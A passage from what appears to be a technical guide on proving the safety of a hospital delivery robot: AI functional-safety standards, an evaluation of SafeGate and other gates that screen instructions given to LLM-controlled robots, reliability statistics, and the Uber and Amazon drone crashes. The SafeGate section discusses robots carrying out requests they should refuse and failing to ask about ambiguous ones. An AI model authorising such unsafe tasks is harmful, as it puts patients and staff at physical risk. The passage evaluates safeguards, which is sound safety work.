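The general functional safety standards have lagged behind. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, notes that established functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. The report deals with three uses, each of which could occur on the delivery robot:

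- AI inside a safety function, such as a learned detector that decides when to slow down for people.
- A conventional safety function that guards equipment controlled by AI, such as the scanner's stop protecting people from a learned route planner.
- AI that helps engineers develop a safety function, such as a language model drafting code for the safety controller.

TR 5469 classifies AI technology by how far it can comply with existing standards, and each use by its effect on the system. Together, the two classifications give a rough idea of the risk. TR 5469 also warns that if a model keeps learning in service, its behaviour gradually drifts from what was tested. The delivery robot's detector should therefore stay fixed between releases. Keeping it fixed may also simplify the legal position, since the Machinery Regulation has special rules for self-evolving safety components.

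India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). But a technical report only gives information, so a manufacturer can't comply with it as it would with a standard. Requirements are to come in a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for Part 1, says Part 1 covers the same three uses and works alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3 contains examples, and comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Anyone citing the specification in a safety case should first check which parts ISO has published.

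### Robots that follow spoken or written instructions

Some robots now use a large language model to turn an instruction such as "bring the patient some coffee" into a plan or program. Others use a vision-language-action model, which produces movements directly from camera images and an instruction. Both can fail in ways that a person detector can't. They may misunderstand a request, choose a dangerous way to carry it out, or follow a request they should have refused.

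Failure taxonomies for these robots still mostly classify unfinished tasks. Under the scheme in *Embodied First Exam*, for instance, a robot that spills coffee on the floor and one that spills it on a patient could get the same labels. Research on humanoids also has gaps. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies and finds that most of the work concerns physical safety, with less on cybersecurity and standards.

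Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, try to catch dangerous instructions before the robot acts. Their system, SafeGate, works in six steps:

1. A language model looks for hazards in the instruction alone, then in the surroundings, then for the particular person. Each time it considers physical, psychological, operational and later consequences.
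2. The software matches each hazard to a template with conditions for preventing it. People wrote the original templates, drawing on the service robot standard ISO 13482.
3. Fixed rules authorise the task, reject it or ask for more information. A severe hazard that nothing can prevent leads to rejection.
4. For an authorised task, the software compiles a "contract" of conditions, such as a minimum distance between a hot drink and people.
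5. It checks the proposed plan against the contract before the robot moves.
6. It checks the conditions again before and after each action, and halts the robot if one fails.

Obi and colleagues tested the first three steps on 230 synthetic tasks. They compared SafeGate with two ordinary language models and with SELP and RoboGuard, which check instructions against constraints. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used the language model GPT-4o.

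| System | Safe tasks authorised (of 83) | Unsafe tasks authorised (of 100) | Ambiguous tasks it asked about (of 46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43 | 0 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 10 | 0 | 33 |
| SELP | 71 | 26 | Can't ask |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 | Can't ask |

The last column comes from the published percentages, which fit 46 ambiguous tasks and therefore 229 tasks in total, one fewer than stated.

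SafeGate clearly did best at separating safe from unsafe tasks, but it did poorly on ambiguous tasks, where the right response was to ask. It asked about only 13 of 46, whereas GPT-4o alone asked about 42. The headline figure of zero unsafe authorisations excludes these tasks. Zero out of 100 is also weaker evidence than it may seem, since a system that wrongly authorised 2% of unsafe tasks would still have about a 13% chance of authorising none of the 100.

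In simulation, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous scenarios, while RoboGuard authorised 28 of them. The test included no safe scenarios, so a system that refused every instruction would have done as well as SafeGate. The trials on a physical robot gave only qualitative results. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are also old models by now, and newer ones may depend less on the surrounding rules.

The fixed rules in step 3 make SafeGate look more predictable than it is. They authorise any task for which the language model reports no hazard or important unknown, including a dangerous task if the model overlooks the danger. When the model finds a hazard that has no template, the system prompts the user to create one, but a nurse in the middle of a shift is unlikely to write a good safety specification.

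The contract has a similar weakness because it relies on the robot's perception. If the detector misses a patient, the minimum distance between the coffee and the nearest person will appear to be satisfied.

Vision-language-action models are harder to check this way. SafeGate could still screen the instruction, but there may be no written plan to examine before the robot moves. Protection then has to act on the movement itself. If somebody tells the delivery robot to hurry, the safety controller still trips at 1.3 m/s, whichever model controls the robot.

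A speed limit does not stop a robot from leaving a box where somebody will trip over it or giving medicine to the wrong patient. The simplest protection against these hazards is to restrict what people can ask the robot to do. The delivery robot could accept only destinations from a fixed list and keep its medicine drawer locked until a nurse opens it.

### What the safety case can claim

For the camera, the manufacturer can claim a tested level of performance, such as "in corridor light within the stated limits, detector version 7 found 2,997 of 3,000 approaching people before they were 2.2 m away". The claim needs evidence about who those people were, how they moved and whether the testers chose them independently of the developers. It applies only to that version, running on the computer and camera used in the tests.

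Even if the detector completely missed only 1 person in 1,000, a robot that met 20 approaching people an hour would have 0.02 such failures per hour, which is 20,000 times the limit for performance level d.

The longer scanner field or a permanently lower speed therefore has to protect the walking visitor. With the longer field, the camera still helps the robot slow down earlier and make fewer abrupt stops.

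Covering the camera lens is a simple way to test whether the robot's safety depends on its person detector. If the robot can still stop in time for everyone the safety case covers, failing to detect someone only reduces comfort. If it can't, the detector is part of a safety function, even if it is labelled "driver assistance" in the design documents.

Conventional sensors cannot detect some hazards. A laser scanner can measure how far away a patient is, but not whether the patient is about to faint. If the robot's safety depends on detecting that, the manufacturer should limit the task or have a staff member stay with the patient.

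## Deciding how much testing and field experience can prove

Suppose the manufacturer's 100 delivery robots have driven themselves for a total of 200,000 hours over a year, and nobody has recorded a dangerous failure of the protective stop. The manufacturer wants the safety case to include a failure rate based on this record. The calculated failure rate covers only the hardware, so a rate for the software has to come mainly from running it.

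### The rule of three

Assume that dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). The bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/T

If robots run for T hours without a dangerous failure, we can be 95% confident that their dangerous failure rate is below about 3/T per hour. The fleet ran for 200,000 hours in its first year, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 15 times the limit for performance level d.

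To support a rate below one in a million per hour, the fleet needs 3 million hours. Only the hours when a robot is driving itself should count. Each robot does this for 2,000 hours a year, so 100 robots need 15 years, with no change to the software. Counting all 6,000 hours that each robot runs in a year, including waiting and charging, would wrongly shorten this to five years. A single dangerous failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and adds almost nine years to the 15.

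Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95% confidence" means a system with a rate worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. To get that probability, an assessor also has to state what seemed likely before the test.

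### What the rule assumes

The rule requires constant use, unchanged software and somebody noticing every failure. All three are hard to achieve in a hospital.

An hour in an empty corridor at night adds as much to the total as an hour at visiting time. If the robots do two-thirds of their driving at night, only 1 million of 3 million hours are busy. Repeating the same routes in the same conditions also adds less evidence than the number of hours suggests, because a fault that occurs only on wet floors won't appear in a dry summer. Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when test runs are related in this way, an assessor with too little initial confidence can eventually become less confident as failure-free hours accumulate. The assessor may start to see a very long run without failures as evidence of easy conditions more than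 of good software.

Each software release restarts the count of driving hours, unless the team can show that the old evidence still applies. With four releases a year, each one gets 50,000 hours of driving, which supports a rate below 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour at best. A separate safety controller helps because the manufacturer can update the planner without changing the controller's software. But a new planner may drive towards people more often or from different angles, so the controller's old record doesn't fully apply either.

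Failures are also easy to miss. If the protective stop fails and the nurse steps aside, she may never report it. If staff notice only half of the dangerous failures, the bound doubles to 6/T. The manufacturer can find late or missing stops by having a program compare the scanner's records with the brake commands, but this would not reveal cases where the scanner never detected the person.

### Rates that testing can't reach

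Aviation has much stricter targets than delivery robots. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. With ten copies, about as many as anyone can usually afford, it would take 114,000 years.

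They also reject two shortcuts. The first is to fit a reliability growth model, which predicts the failure rate after the latest repair from the failures found so far. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as researchers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, reaching the aviation target would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

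The second shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine the outputs by voting. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will almost never fail together. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than there would be if the versions failed independently.

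Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for T hours without failure should give it only a 50% chance of running for another T hours without failure. Evidence of a good development process doesn't help as much as one might hope. If a company's last eight products all met their targets, and nothing else is known, the ninth has a 9 in 10 chance of meeting its target.

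These arguments are over 30 years old, but they depend on arithmetic rather than on the technology of the time. They still allow testing to demonstrate some useful failure rates. Butler and Finelli class rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour as "moderate reliability", which includes the delivery robot's target of 10⁻⁶. Testing for fifteen years without an update is possible in principle, but no manufacturer would wait that long to sell its robots.

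IEC 61508's advice on probabilistic testing seems inconsistent. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends probabilistic testing most strongly for software at SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Why fewer bugs may not mean less danger

A falling bug count can be weak evidence of a low failure rate, but a manufacturer that can't measure the rate may offer the count instead. Suppose the software in a fleet of robots has 60 dangerous faults. Fifty-nine of them each cause a dangerous failure once in 5,000 years of fleet operation, and the other causes one every five years. If the developers fix the 59, the bug count falls by 98% but the rate of dangerous failures falls by less than 6%.

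Faults do vary as much as this extreme example suggests. Adams studied large IBM systems and found many faults that each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini put these at about a third of all the faults, but *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites the same study for a figure of over 60%. Even if the lower figure is right, developers could fix many bugs without making the software much more reliable.

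How testers look for bugs affects which ones they find. Ordinary driving tends to reveal the faults that cause the most failures. Tests of difficult scenarios can find a fault that ordinary driving would almost never trigger, such as one that needs a bed, a wheelchair and an open lift door at the same time. But a team that spreads its tests evenly over 200 unusual scenarios may miss the worst fault if it appears in everyday corridors. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues show mathematically that neither approach is always better, so it makes sense to use both.

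Reliability growth models can give good forecasts for modest reliability targets, and a team can check a model by comparing its earlier predictions with what happened. But reliability improves more slowly as testing continues, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, the estimated time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the total testing time rose almost 12-fold.

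Reliability growth models are most misleading just after a repair. Most of them assume that repairs work, or average out the ones that don't. But a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it fixed, and the model can't account for the new fault until it causes a failure. Suppose the delivery robot's developers correct a slow stop and accidentally make the controller ignore people near the edge of its field of view. The model would predict another small improvement. Its forecasts can help developers plan how many testers to hire next month, but they aren't a sound basis for judging whether today's release is safe.

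### Adding evidence from before the test

Bayesian methods can combine test results with what engineers already know. But they usually require a complete prior distribution, which specifies how likely every possible failure rate is before the test. Nobody has a good basis for that much detail, and the details strongly affect the result when there are few or no failures.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, helped to develop, asks for less. An assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁸ per hour". Infinitely many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. For n hours without failure, Zhao, Salako and colleagues derive this lower limit on the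 assessor's confidence that the rate is below p:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here ε is the low rate that the engineers aimed for, and θ is the assessor's initial confidence that they achieved it. For the delivery robot, with ε = 10⁻⁸ and p = 10⁻⁶, reaching 95% confidence takes:

| Initial confidence | Failure-free hours | Years for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million | 26 |
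| 50% | 3.0 million | 15 |
| 90% | 0.75 million | 4 |
| 95% | None | 0 |

The last row shows how much the result can depend on the initial belief, so a reviewer should ask where the 90% came from. It could rest on eight earlier controllers that all achieved 10⁻⁸, but confirming that by the rule of three would take 300 million failure-free hours for each one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing the belief on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods. This is more convincing, though somebody still has to convert proof of the subsystem's properties into a percentage.

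The method is strict once failures occur. In a car example with 43 deaths, it requires about 79 billion miles of driving to support a claim that classical statistics would support with 5 billion.

A reliability assessment can still be too optimistic if the failure records lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. In one calculation, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. To regain 95% confidence, an assessor who distinguishes the two types of failure needs about a thousand times as many further correct decisions as one who doesn't. Under weaker initial assumptions, no number is enough. These are worst cases, but they give the hospital a good reason to record whether a "scanner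 fault" was a missed danger or a false alarm.

### A narrower claim for the protective stop

A claim about one simple function is much easier to test than a claim about the whole robot. The protective stop has to work only when somebody enters the field, so the manufacturer can count demands instead of hours. The rule of three then puts the probability of failure per demand below about 3/n if all n stops succeed.

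Running 30,000 stops on a test track with a dummy, at one stop every 30 seconds, takes a little over ten days of continuous testing. If all the stops succeed, they support a failure probability below 1 in 10,000. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s never allowed anyone to assume a better figure for safety-critical software.

Suppose field records show that the robot has to make this stop for a person once in 100 hours of driving. Multiplying that rate by the probability that the stop fails gives less than one failed stop in a million hours, and the testing takes days instead of years.

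The calculation is valid only if the test stops resemble real ones, including stops on wet floors, with worn brakes and for people who are hard to detect. The field records omit anyone the scanner missed, because no stop occurred. A failure of the shared scanner can both create the need for a stop and prevent it. The result therefore covers the controller and brakes better than it covers detection. It also doesn't replace the development process that ISO 13849 requires for level d.

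In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

Introducing the robots in stages also limits the risk. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) calls this "confidence bootstrapping", in which early safe operation supports the next, larger step. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for somebody with no prior opinion gives a 91% chance of another 2,000 clean hours after 20,000, but only a 50% chance of another 20,000. A cautious manufacturer would therefore add robots slowly at first, and probably run them at a lower speed.

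### Near misses

Near misses are more common than injuries, so they provide data sooner. Self-driving car companies often count disengagements, which are the times a human driver takes over from the software. Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn against treating this count as a measure of safety. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger that passes without consequences. As the software improves, they may also trust it too much and pay less attention. A company judged on disengagements has an incentive to reduce them even when taking over would be safer.

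The delivery robot's count of protective stops has the same problem. If it falls from thirty a shift to five, the planner may be avoiding people better, or the technician may have shortened the protective field to 0.6 m. The team should investigate individual stops to find new hazards and use the count to estimate how often the robot needs the protective-stop function. Neither use requires assuming that fewer stops mean fewer injuries.

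### What self-driving cars have shown

Self-driving cars have now driven enough miles for some direct comparisons with human drivers. Waymo (2026) reports 220 million miles without a human driver through the end of March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The company estimates the reduction at 47 crashes, which implies about 3 crashes instead of an expected 50, a gap too large to be plausibly due to chance.

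The results for individual cities are weaker. In Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 5.4 million miles, where human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2. But human drivers would also have none over that distance about 30% of the time. The reduction in less severe crashes, which was statistically significant, is better evidence.

Safety is even harder to prove for deaths alone because they are so rare. At the American rate for 2013, one would expect only 2.4 in 220 million miles. The classical rule requires 275 million miles without a death to show that a self-driving car is no more deadly than a human driver. Conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car's death rate is 100 times lower than humans', and 476 million if only 10% confident. Waymo's headline figure combines deaths with serious injuries,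 so it doesn't settle whether its cars are more deadly than human drivers.

The record also covers years in which Waymo surely changed its software many times. It is good evidence that the company manages such changes well, but it isn't a test of the current version alone. Analysts also cite the limitation that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

These comparisons all require mileage data. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that American autonomous vehicles had about 1.9 times as many incidents with injury or damage in 2025 as in 2024. Yet incidents per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4, because the vehicles drove 3.3 times as far. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares types of crash without using mileage, so it can cover every company that reports crashes but cannot show how often crashes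 happen.

### Simulation

The manufacturer could run 1,000 simulated delivery robots in real time and reach 3 million hours in 125 days. If none of them failed dangerously, the rule of three would support a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours, but only for the simulated robot.

Simulation is very good at finding problems. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) ran over 5,000 simulated flights designed to challenge the obstacle avoidance of the drone autopilot PX4. Some of the drones flew too close to obstacles or hit them. In two sets of flights, 64% and 89% of the unsafe states followed erratic steering commands. A monitor that looked for such commands sometimes gave warning up to 50 seconds ahead, but at most 74% of its warnings correctly predicted danger.

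The same simulated flight could pass in one run and fail in the next, because the software, sensors and simulator all behave slightly randomly. A single passing run therefore proves little. If a scenario fails 10% of the time, testers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

There is much less evidence on how well simulated results carry over to physical robots. Sun and colleagues' monitor for humanoids, one of the few examples with figures for both, missed almost ten times as large a share of unsafe states on the physical robot as in simulation. This ratio comes from only a few physical runs and may be very different elsewhere, but it is a good reason not to copy a failure rate from a simulator into a safety case.

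Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose a way to check a simulator and illustrate it with invented numbers. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (about 2.3%). The team testing it wants 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but the data give only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%, which is still too low, so the team has to improve the simulator.

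More simulated runs reduce the random error in the simulated estimate, but they don't correct a simulator that leaves out wet floors. Comparing simulated runs with real ones also works badly for rare failures, as the researchers acknowledge. If neither 500 real runs nor the simulator produces a dangerous failure, the results agree even if the simulator omits a condition that would cause an accident.

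*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends that teams state and justify the purpose of each simulation, make the tests as repeatable as possible, and justify any changes needed to run the system in the simulator. For the delivery robot, justifying the changes might mean explaining why the simulated planner receives the robot's exact position when the real one has to estimate it.

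### Matching evidence to claims

The table gives the strongest claim each type of evidence can support for the delivery robot. All statistical bounds are at 95% confidence.

| Evidence | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| 200,000 driving hours with no dangerous failure | Rate below 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, for this software and this use |
| 3 million such hours | Rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, under the same conditions |
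| 750,000 such hours, plus a justified 90% belief that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ | Rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour |
| 30,000 successful stops on a test track | Stop fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands like those tested |
| Field record of an earlier release | Starting belief about the new release, if the team can show that the change is unlikely to make it worse |
| Proof about a small program | The modelled program has the stated property; no failure rate |
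| Tests of chosen scenarios | Robot passed those scenarios; no failure rate |
| 3 million simulated hours with no dangerous failure | Rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour in the simulator; for the physical robot, only as far as other evidence shows that the two match |
| Count of protective stops | How often the robot detects a need to stop, if the settings haven't changed |
| Falling bug count or growth model | Forecast of the testing work ahead; no claim about the safety of the latest release |

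## Checking the safety case against the bug record and accidents

Tests and field hours only support claims that somebody thought to make. The delivery robot's safety argument had no branch for reversing, and another 30,000 successful stops would not have revealed this. A reviewer can find missing claims by taking past bugs and accidents, from this robot and others, and checking whether the argument has a claim that deals with each one.

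### From a recorded failure to a defeater

The reviewer needs the issue tracker, the ward log, accident reports about similar machines and the argument itself, and then works through the record one class at a time:

1. Pick the most dangerous real example in the class.
2. Restate it as a failure mode at an output, and work out what the robot would do with a person nearby.
3. Find the claim that covers this case, and check that its context and evidence cover it too.
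4. If no claim does, write a defeater, a specific reason to doubt the argument.

With the seven fault classes of the ROBUST collection, the result for the delivery robot might be:

| Fault class | Example | Claim that covers it | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| General programming | Planner crashes during a turn; driver repeats the last command | None; the argument leaves out the driver's timeout | D1: robot hits a patient beside it |
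| Build and deployment | Missing package stops the planner from starting | None needed; robot stays in its dock | – |
| Run-time configuration | Technician shortens the 1.0 m field to 0.6 m | G5, but only for fields that the software selects | D2: robot hits a person standing still |
| Concurrency | Two threads in the safety controller delay the braking command | G4, if the timing analysis included both threads | – |
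| Evolution | New scanner firmware reports people later | G4, but its evidence is for the old firmware | D3: braking starts too late |
| Models | Workshop fits wheels 20% larger, so 1.2 m/s reads as 1.0 m/s | G5, through the second speed measurement | – |
| Systems | Logging program fills the memory of the planner's computer | None | D4: driver's timeout comes too late |

A large class needs more than one example. General programming includes more than half of the ROBUST bugs, so the reviewer should go through that class five times, once for each failure mode. The reviewer should then go through the ward log, because it includes incidents in which the software worked as intended.

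### Closing a defeater

A defeater can concern the claim, the evidence, or the step between them. The claim that the team has found all the software's contributions is false, because the robot can reverse into people. The evidence for the stopping distance is weak if the testers used only new brake pads. If the test dummy always stood still, every measurement may be correct without supporting a claim about people who walk. Reviewers easily miss this last kind of problem, because they can check every document and find no mistake.

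"Testing may be inadequate" is a poor defeater, since nobody could ever settle it. "Nobody has tested the stop with brakes at their wear limit" is a good one, and a technician could settle it in an afternoon. There are four ways to close a defeater:

- Show that it is false. For D4, the team could fill the computer's memory on purpose and time the driver's response.
- Change the robot. If that test fails, the team can move the timeout to the safety controller, which would apply the brakes when the planner stops sending fresh commands. This closes D4 but only part of D1, because the robot still travels 1.08 m after a crash. It also needs a lower turning speed or side scanners. For D2, the set-up program can reject any field shorter than the stopping distance.
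- Narrow the claim. The manufacturer could exclude reversing near people, but then something has to prevent the robot from doing it.
- Accept it. No design can guarantee that the robot never halts in a resuscitation team's way. The manufacturer might accept the remaining risk because staff can release the brakes and push the robot aside.

An accepted defeater should stay in the safety case with the reason for accepting it, the name of the person who accepted it, and a condition for reopening it, such as a drill in which staff take more than ten seconds to move the robot. The person who accepts it shouldn't be the one who wrote the argument. The hospital should also see the list of accepted defeaters, because its patients bear the risk.

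A lack of reports is the weakest answer to a defeater because so many failures go unreported. If a safety case has no open or accepted defeaters in the week before launch, the most likely explanation is that nobody looked very hard for them.

### What bug studies leave out

The bug record also has gaps. It covers the kinds of failure that researchers could collect, which are not quite the same as the kinds that injure people. A reviewer who finds a claim in the safety case for every recorded class of failure may therefore still miss some that could cause injuries.

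Most of the published bugs come from open-source code, not from safety controllers. Timperley and colleagues chose their seven systems deliberately and don't claim that these represent all ROS software, let alone other robot software. Kobuki has a component called a safety controller, which responds to the bumper, but it is part of the same open-source ROS software. Chen and colleagues left out middleware and the ROS client libraries, so their 121 bugs can't include a fault in the code that delivers the messages. The bug classes are still useful for deciding what to ask about a certified controller, but the counts can't be used to estimate how often such bugs occur in one. Manufacturers could provide some of the missing data by publishing the field failures of their safety controllers, even anonymously. The main ROS bug studies of 2024 and 2025 still had only public repositories to work with.

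The samples also consist almost entirely of solved problems. Of the 221 ROBUST bugs, 219 have a repair, and Chen and colleagues included only bugs that had one. Failures that developers never explained are missing, and those may be the ones most likely to recur. The delivery robot's cancellation bug appeared in 2 of 9 attempts. A developer who tried twice to reproduce it would have had about a 60% chance, (7/9)², of seeing nothing and closing the report. A manufacturer can narrow this gap in its own tracker by having the reviewer read every report closed as "cannot reproduce".

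Neither study records hours of use, and injury statistics often lack them too. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* analyses severe injury reports to OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, and finds 54 accidents with stationary robots and 23 with mobile ones. There may have been fewer mobile robots in use, so the lower count doesn't show that they are safer. Self-driving car companies publish their mileage, and a hospital could get similar data for delivery robots by asking for running hours in the purchase contract.

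Bug studies mostly infer harm, as with ROBUST's educated guesses about effects on the whole robot. Injury records document harm but can leave its cause to be inferred. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*, an entry in an online register of robot incidents, is based on a short OSHA account from 2021. A worker was working on one automated guided vehicle when a second one approached and hit his leg with its forks. The second vehicle's scanner may have failed, been switched off, or not covered the forks. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes a 2018 death in more detail. A worker adjusted a sensor, had the robots restarted, watched two cycles and walked in during the third. The account doesn't mention the software or explain why the robot kept moving with a person inside.

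So neither bug records nor injury records connect software faults to injuries. Shared incident data would have to link the two, at least by giving the software version and the state of the safety functions at the time. As of 2026, registers have made incidents easier to find, but they can't add details that nobody wrote down. The OSHA study calls for more structured and detailed accounts. Official investigators also choose which incidents to investigate. According to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) declined to investigate a delivery drone that clipped an internet cable, though the aviation regulator did investigate. From January 2027, the version log under the EU's Machinery Regulation should at least supply the software version.

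Missing requirements seldom become bug reports, partly because developers see the robot doing what they designed it to do. ROBUST excludes deliberate design decisions, which is sensible for a bug study but means that it leaves out dangerous ones. The remedy may not involve code either. After the forklift death at the bottling plant in Washington State, the plant bought long-handled tools for snipping off plastic strips (Claims Journal, 2019), a fix that no software tracker would list. A manufacturer can add a category for "worked as designed, but the design was wrong" and have ward staff help fill it. Trials on physical robots also help. The robot arm that Farrell and colleagues describe, designed to grasp space debris, had 20 written requirements, and physical tests exposed limitations that simulation had not.

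The last gap is in what certificates cover. A certificate for the delivery robot's scanner or safety controller doesn't extend to its planner, and buyers may not notice the difference. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the industrial robot standard, excludes healthcare robots, so a certificate under it would be poor evidence for an arm that a hospital mounts on its delivery robot. A certificate also can't protect anyone from later changes to the machine. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Use of palletising machines and other automated equipment on board* (2026) reports that a person became trapped inside a machine on a factory trawler because safety barriers had been removed.

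Certified middleware would narrow part of this gap. In 2021, the certification body TÜV Nord approved a version of ROS 2 from the software company Apex.AI for the strictest level of the car standard ISO 26262. Such software can support claims that messages arrive on time, but a planner running on it can still send the wrong velocity. A robot manufacturer would also have to show that the car certificate satisfies machinery standards.

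### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own automated driving system, which was in control, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Response |
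|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated as stationary |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the SUV's lane | Detects an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
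| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently |

The system detected the woman crossing the road in plenty of time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software didn't assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their movement, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

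Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. It relied on the operator during that second but did not alert her that the delay had begun. She was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the software did not brake hard, and the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

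Uber removed the delay after the crash, but that change alone would have made little difference, and predicting the pedestrian's path correctly mattered more. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV was about 22 m away and travelling at 43 mph. Uber's software allowed braking to build up by only 5 m/s² each second, to a maximum of 7 m/s². By a rough calculation from these figures, the SUV would still have hit her at about 35 mph if it had started braking immediately. With the build-up of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

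The system did not report any sensor or system failure during the trip, so a reviewer would have found no malfunctions. The reviewer could still have looked for defeaters, starting with "the operator isn't watching the road". Uber already had cameras pointed at its operators, but the NTSB found that the company rarely used its means of checking on them, even after it had cut the number of operators in each vehicle from two to one. Reviewing those recordings for an afternoon might have shown whether operators were watching the road.

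The other obvious defeater is "people cross here without a crosswalk". Somebody could have surveyed the 11.2-mile test loop the vehicle was on. Beside the crash site, the median had signs telling people not to cross and a brick pattern that looked like a path. A count in June 2018 found 66 pedestrians on that stretch in a day, though a nearby musical event probably raised the number.

Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is reassuring about that crossing, but it is much weaker evidence that the software would prevent an unexpected accident, because the developers already knew which accident they had to prevent.

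### Two drones in Oregon

On 16 December 2024, an Amazon delivery drone on a test flight in Pendleton, Oregon, switched off its six propellers at 66 m and fell. Four minutes later a second drone did the same. Nobody was hurt. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), citing NTSB documents, explains that faulty lidar readings led the software to treat the drones as landed. A software update had made the lidar more prone to error in rain.

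RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB's record of one of the crashes, which lists the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update. The failure was clearly systematic, since both drones failed in the same way under the same conditions.

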